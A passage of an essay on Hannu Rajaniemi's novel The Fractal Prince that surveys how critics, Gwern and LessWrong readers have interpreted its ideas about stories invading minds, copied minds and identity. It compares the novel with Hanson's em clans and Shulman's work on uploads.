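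If a self is a pattern, some of it can exist in another brain. Hofstadter draws his evidence for this largely from his marriage. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* reports that he sometimes thought of himself and his wife Carol, who died in 1993, as "one individual with two bodies". The blog post *But the soul lives on!* quotes an interview in which he says that versions of a dead person's soul remain in other people's brains, though each is "a less detailed copy".

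Rajaniemi told Jewell that when two people know each other, each has a model of the other, which includes a model of the first, and so on in an "infinite recursion". He thinks that "given a suitable framework around it", somebody could use this effect to invade and take over another mind. In EU-China International Literary Festival's *Consciousness loops can actually inhabit another person's consciousness*, he says that stories can do this by embedding something in a mind that takes over the brain, and that the really powerful ones change us "in a very real way". He also describes the novel, with its tales inside tales, as an attempt at a strange loop in book form.

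### What the novel has to add

A story can change someone without replacing them, and Hofstadter's view supports only the claim that it can change them. He may know what Carol would have said about almost anything, but he has never woken up as her. The recursion doesn't help the case for replacement much, because each step loses detail. If each model kept a tenth of what it copied, the third would have a thousandth of the original.

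A spoken story also carries very little information. An hour of talk is about 9,000 words, or 50,000 letters and spaces, and at roughly one bit per letter that makes about 50,000 bits. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. The listener can already see, walk and speak, so their brain can supply a lot of what is missing. A short rule can also generate endless detail, as in a fractal, but the smell of one man's train doesn't follow from a rule. Somebody who heard Zaybak's story would have to imagine a train of their own, so part of any ghul made by words alone would come from the victim's own mind.

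Even a very good mental model of a person needs a way to take control of the mind imagining it. People often imagine one another, and their brains almost always keep track of whose thoughts are whose. A widower can imagine his late wife objecting to new curtains and still buy them.

Rajaniemi's "suitable framework" therefore has to supply both detail and control. The most likely candidate in Sirr is the nanotechnology. Reimer says that hearing a story can deform a body just as the desert sand can, which no ordinary story could do. If the right words command the machines in or around a listener, those machines could carry far more of a mind than speech does and connect it to the body.

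The history of the Aun also supports this. For ages they lived in human heads as stories and could only persuade people to remember them. The body thefts began only after the Collapse, when one of the Aun told Zaybak the secret.

In the third novel, the All-Defector is inside Chen's guberniya, where it has almost unlimited computing power to model its opponents. According to TV Tropes, le Flambeur beats it by making it model him so accurately that some of the models break free.

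## How reviewers and rationalist readers have understood the book

Most reviewers of *The Fractal Prince* in 2012 and 2013 admired it but had trouble following it. Gary K. Wolfe warned in his Locus review (*Gary K. Wolfe reviews Hannu Rajaniemi*, November 2012) that almost every sentence has an unfamiliar word in it. He thought Rajaniemi had more stories than the book could comfortably hold, and that readers who had just found their bearings in one were soon thrown into another. Several of the stories still moved him, including the one in which Tawaddud shows Abu Nuwas the poor districts of Sirr, where she treats people infected with wildcode.

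Alexander, in Reactor, praised the sentences and the structure but found le Flambeur's half of the novel cold, because its stakes are so abstract that it is hard to tell what he wants. He warmed to Tawaddud at once. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly preferred le Flambeur's wit and thought the *Arabian Nights* material never quite worked beside the hard science fiction. Truslow, in Strange Horizons, thought that material gave the novel its finest idea, storytelling as a way into other minds, but also its worst parts, the flying carpets and jinni bodyguards, which she found clichéd and "somewhat uncomfortably Orientalist".

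She mainly objects that the jargon hides the story. One chapter reveals several important plot points, but readers can easily miss them because it opens with a Sobornost fleet attacking the zoku from behind a cosmic string and then gets harder to follow. Goldschlager, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes the same battle and asks for more help with the physics. She would also have liked a glossary or an appendix on the history, though she admits that either would probably spoil the mystery.

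As recently as 2025, a blogger finished the book unsure what had happened. *Review: The Fractal Prince* (2025) gives it four stars out of five and calls its method a "worldbuilding firehose". The Guardian's critic, quoted in BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of The Fractal Prince by Hannu Rajaniemi*, compared the novel to "a mannequin rather than a real boy" but thought nothing else in current science fiction was quite like it.

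Few of these reviewers discuss the ethics of copying minds. Wolfe explains in a parenthesis that gogols are uploaded minds used as slaves, but doesn't discuss this further. Alexander includes the word in a list of difficult terms. The Publishers Weekly reviewer, who had only a paragraph, doesn't mention copied minds.

Goldschlager is the exception, at least on identity. She asks how much memory a person can lose and still be the same person, and she notices how much Mieli worries about having let someone copy her. But when she quotes a battle passage that includes a mind in a missile warhead, she wants the "deficit angle" explained. Readers who are still working out what the words mean have little attention left for the person inside the missile. This may be the most serious problem with the jargon, and none of the reviewers mentions it.

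### Is it technobabble?

Gwern, an essayist with many rationalist readers, had the same trouble at first. Gwern read *The Quantum Thief* in May 2014 and the two sequels the following January, and enjoyed them but felt too confused to write a proper review. The books made sense on a second reading, which Gwern began in August 2022 while ill with COVID. Gwern's *‘Sci-Fi’ directory* dates the resulting essay to 2022, but Gwern mentions finishing it shortly before Vernor Vinge died in March 2024.

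In the *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, Gwern replies to readers who think the science is made up. Gwern argues that it sounds like nonsense, and Rajaniemi doesn't defend it, but the books mostly describe real things that few readers have heard of. Gwern contrasts them with the manga *Ghost in the Shell*, which Masamune Shirow filled with notes on his research, though nearly everything technical in it turned out to be nonsense.

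The battle that troubled Truslow and Goldschlager is a good test. A cosmic string is a hypothetical thread of energy left over from the early universe. Space around a straight string is flat but missing a thin wedge, so light from one object can reach an observer around both sides of the string and produce two images. The missing angle is 8πGμ/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *c* the speed of light and μ the string's mass per metre.

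Rajaniemi's string is ten kilometres long and heavier than Earth. Its mass per metre, μ, is therefore at least 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms, and the missing angle is about 2.3 seconds of arc, too small for the naked eye but easy to detect with a good telescope. In the novel the string makes the zoku "see double", as a string like this should. The value of *G*μ/*c*², about 4 × 10⁻⁷, is also close to what physicists have calculated for strings that formed when the universe was hot enough to unite its basic forces, so Rajaniemi seems to have calculated the mass he gave it.

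Another of Gwern's examples is weaker. Gwern thinks the ideal reader would know the "zero-determinant" strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with which one player can force a fixed relation between both players' average scores. Suppose mutual betrayal gives each player 1 point, mutual cooperation gives each 3, and a lone betrayer earns 5 while the victim gets nothing. A player can then ensure that, on average, their own score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, but still averages only 1.91 against the player's 3.73. These strategies would suit the Dilemma Prison. Gwern dates their discovery to about 2008, but William Press and Freeman Dyson published it in 2012, two years after *The Quantum Thief*, so it could have influenced the later books but probably not the prison's first appearance.

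Gwern is mostly right about the science, but that doesn't answer Truslow. She uses the word "technobabble", but her complaint is that the technical language buries the plot, which even accurate language can do. Goldschlager thinks the physics is genuine and asks for more of it. Gwern half agrees with them, conceding that a novelist who never stops to explain will look like the many writers who misuse quantum mechanics. Rajaniemi doesn't print references at the back of his novels, as Peter Watts does, or work through the physics in the text, as Greg Egan does with his invented physics.

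### Wanting the same things

In his main argument, Gwern extends the point about Founder codes to identity in general. He argues that the trilogy's powerful characters regard people who fundamentally want the same thing as the same person.

Gwern draws a bleak conclusion from this. People's wants change over centuries. If wants make people who they are, someone who means to live forever as the same person has to keep wanting the same things. Pellegrini can't stop looking for le Flambeur, and he can't stop stealing or trying to get away from her. On this view, the trilogy is really about le Flambeur's problem of how to escape being himself, even though it looks like a series of heists.

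The best evidence for Gwern's reading is how much of the plot it explains. The Kaminari jewel rejects people whose wishes are unworthy, and none of the people seeking it can become worthy without ceasing to be who they are. So Chen looks for himself as a small child, Pellegrini puts her hopes in Mieli, and a zoku elder wants to be free to care about something besides the zoku. Le Flambeur has himself locked up so that someone kinder will come out. Goldschlager compared the thief's scheme to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does something simple in an absurdly complicated way. On Gwern's reading, the scheme is just as complicated, but the people behind it share one problem.

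Dragons also fit this interpretation. Gwern sees them as the result of unlimited optimisation, which sacrifices every human value to power and growth, so whatever they achieve is worthless. The Founders still have goals a person could have, though they can't change them.

On 13 March 2024 Rajaniemi, posting as hannu (2024), wrote that Gwern "perfectly nails the emotional core of the trilogy" and had spotted Easter eggs he thought nobody would ever find. When a reader replied that the books had made them think about identity and purpose, he answered that this was exactly the point. He had already discussed identity in a 2010 interview that Gwern quotes, where he describes Arsène Lupin, Maurice Leblanc's gentleman thief and the model for le Flambeur. Lupin keeps trying to go straight, and even spends years as a police chief investigating himself, but always goes back to crime. Rajaniemi thought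 him "imprisoned by some higher order of rules, rules of identity", and wondered whether such a man could change in a future where people can switch bodies.

So Gwern is almost certainly right about the trilogy's subject. But Rajaniemi's praise doesn't show that he believes people are what they want, since a novelist can build a story on an idea without believing it.

Gwern asks in the review how to keep track of identity "simply pragmatically, as a security matter", so the claim is about when one copy can safely trust another. Gwern isn't offering the idea as a theory of what a person is, and it would be wrong as one. Two doctors who care only about curing the same disease are still two people, and if one of them dies, the other's survival doesn't save her.

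Even then, wanting the same thing isn't always enough. Chen wants death to end, no matter which chen ends it, so two chens can work together. Pellegrini wants le Flambeur to come back to *her*. Two pellegrinis can have exactly the same wish and still be rivals, since there may be only one le Flambeur to come back. Copies can trust each other if the same outcome would satisfy them all, which identical memories don't guarantee.

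### What LessWrong readers made of it

On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, the novel has come up mainly as a recommendation. *Sci-Fi books micro-reviews* (Halberstadt, 2024), posted there on 24 June 2024, gives short ratings of science fiction books. One commenter on the post called *The Fractal Prince* "a staggering achievement" in which each paragraph is almost a poem, and described its subject as "hierarchical self-slavery on an epic scale". The commenter found "few insights for societal or AGI alignment" in it, meaning the problem of making powerful AI, and the society around it, serve human interests, and recommended Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) for that.

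This reader also objected to the book's "quantum magic". Another commenter answered with a long quotation from Gwern. The commenter recalled two reactions to the trilogy: that no other novel was aimed so squarely at the commenter's own circle, and that hardly anybody outside it would realize the references were real.

A longer LessWrong piece by Mo Putera opens with nearly the same words, so Putera is probably the same person. The piece is probably from early 2025, because it describes a short story by the AI researcher Richard Ngo as recent, and that story appeared on LessWrong in January 2025. Putera treats Gwern's account of identity as one answer to how a person lasts in a world of copies, and presents other people's answers alongside it.

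Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist researcher, is happy to become somebody else over a very long life, as long as he endorses every step. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks a new person replaces him at every moment. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, because they will carry on his projects and relationships. If either is right, a Founder could change without losing anything that matters. The Sobornost has a political reason to disagree, since a chen who stopped wanting what Chen wants would lose his authority.

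Putera has doubts about Sandberg's answer. Putera endorsed each change along the way, yet a younger Putera would be horrified by the result. Small steps add up, since a hundred steps that each kept 99 per cent of what a person cares about would leave only 37 per cent. Le Flambeur takes a bigger risk than Sandberg would, because he enters the Dilemma Prison unable to approve any of the steps.

Ngo expects that people who can copy themselves may start to identify with the whole group of copies, or with a larger collective mind. He points out that people in the past rarely chose the groups they belonged to, and asks whether we could design such groups to be good for their members. In his story *The Gentle Romance*, the members of a shared mind can't agree on whether to settle other stars, so they separate for a while and each decides individually. Gogols don't get that choice, and even asking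 them what they want would show little, because their owners have built in reverence for the minds above them.

### Hanson's clans and the Founders'

Putera compares Ngo's collective minds to the clans in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to use standard social science to predict what a society of uploads, or "ems", would be like. Putera doesn't compare Hanson's clans with the Founders', but the two are similar enough for their differences to be interesting.

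Hanson calls the full set of copies of one human a clan. Employers can copy the best worker as often as they like, so they hire copies of a few outstanding people, and about a thousand clans earn most of the wages. Everyone knows these clans by a single name, such as "John". Competition between copies pushes each copy's wage down towards the cost of running it.

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than we trust our families or identical twins. The clan borrows money, answers for its members' debts and bargains over their pay. It tries to stop members from competing with one another, and even from meeting much. A copy who cheats a customer damages the reputation of every other copy in the clan, so they all have reason to restrain him. The Founders have stronger means of control but less trust. They rely on ranks, defining memories and implanted reverence, yet their copies still go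 to war with each other, perhaps partly because a Founder has no customers to lose.

Copied minds do similar work in Rajaniemi's and Hanson's worlds. Hanson's ems make "spurs", copies that do a job lasting perhaps a few hours and then end or retire. A gogol in a missile is likewise a copy made for one very short job. In each case the owner trains one mind and can then copy it with almost no additional resources.

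The two differ most on consent. A spur remembers being the em who decided that morning to make spurs, and Hanson thinks most ems will see a spur's end as something like forgetting an afternoon. Pellegrini makes the same argument to Mieli, but in Hanson's world the person being copied makes it to herself. Even that isn't wholly reassuring, because the market produces many copies of people who accept such terms and few of people who would refuse. Nearly every em will therefore seem content whether or not the terms are fair. But Hanson also expects the theft of minds to cause moral outrage, whereas the Sobornost gets much of its labour by stealing them.

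The two futures also differ in who profits. In Hanson's, a John works for a pittance, but the clan that gains from his work consists of people with his memories and tastes. The LessWrong commenter's phrase "self-slavery" fits that arrangement well, but it fits the Sobornost only when a Founder's own copies do the drudgery. Most gogols are strangers to the Founder they work for and get no share of the profits. Putera still finds Hanson's future dystopian, even though its workers belong to the clan that profits from them.

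An older paper, Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), is closer to the novels on loyalty. Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could test one mind thoroughly for loyalty, copy it many times, and delete or reset the copies before their values drifted. An army of Mielis who die for a cause she believes in would be one of these groups. Resetting the copies would also be a practical way to meet the condition Gwern finds in the trilogy, that an immortal must never change. Nobody in the LessWrong discussions mentions Shulman's paper, and nothing suggests that it influenced Rajaniemi or that he influenced it.

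### Has the book changed anyone's mind?

There is good evidence that rationalist readers enjoy the trilogy and recommend it to one another, though there are fewer known admirers than there appear to be if Putera wrote both of the enthusiastic LessWrong pieces. There is much less evidence that the trilogy has changed how anyone argues about digital minds. The reader who admired it most in Halberstadt's thread thought it had little to teach about alignment. Putera does use it in an argument, but quotes and discusses Gwern's interpretation rather than any scene from the novels.

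Ideas seem to have travelled mostly from rationalist writing to the books. Gwern suggests that readers will get more from them if they know Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", his 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought more clearly. The zoku's "volition" looks like a playful adaptation of it.

General web searches found no use of "gogol" in Rajaniemi's sense on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss the welfare of digital minds. A search of the preprint server arXiv found one paper, *Approximating the Mathematical Structure of Psychodynamics* (2025). Neither search was thorough, and the philosophy databases may contain more.

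The paper credits Rajaniemi, misspelling his name, and defines a gogol as an approximate duplicate of a human mind, dropping slavery and ownership from the definition. It belongs to quantum cognition, a field that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics to model how people think without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. The paper proposes building a gogol from such a model and running it on a quantum computer, where it could take part in quantum games or secure joint computations.

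According to the paper, Rajaniemi's gogols already run on quantum computers, but in the novels the Sobornost, which owns most of them, won't use quantum technology.
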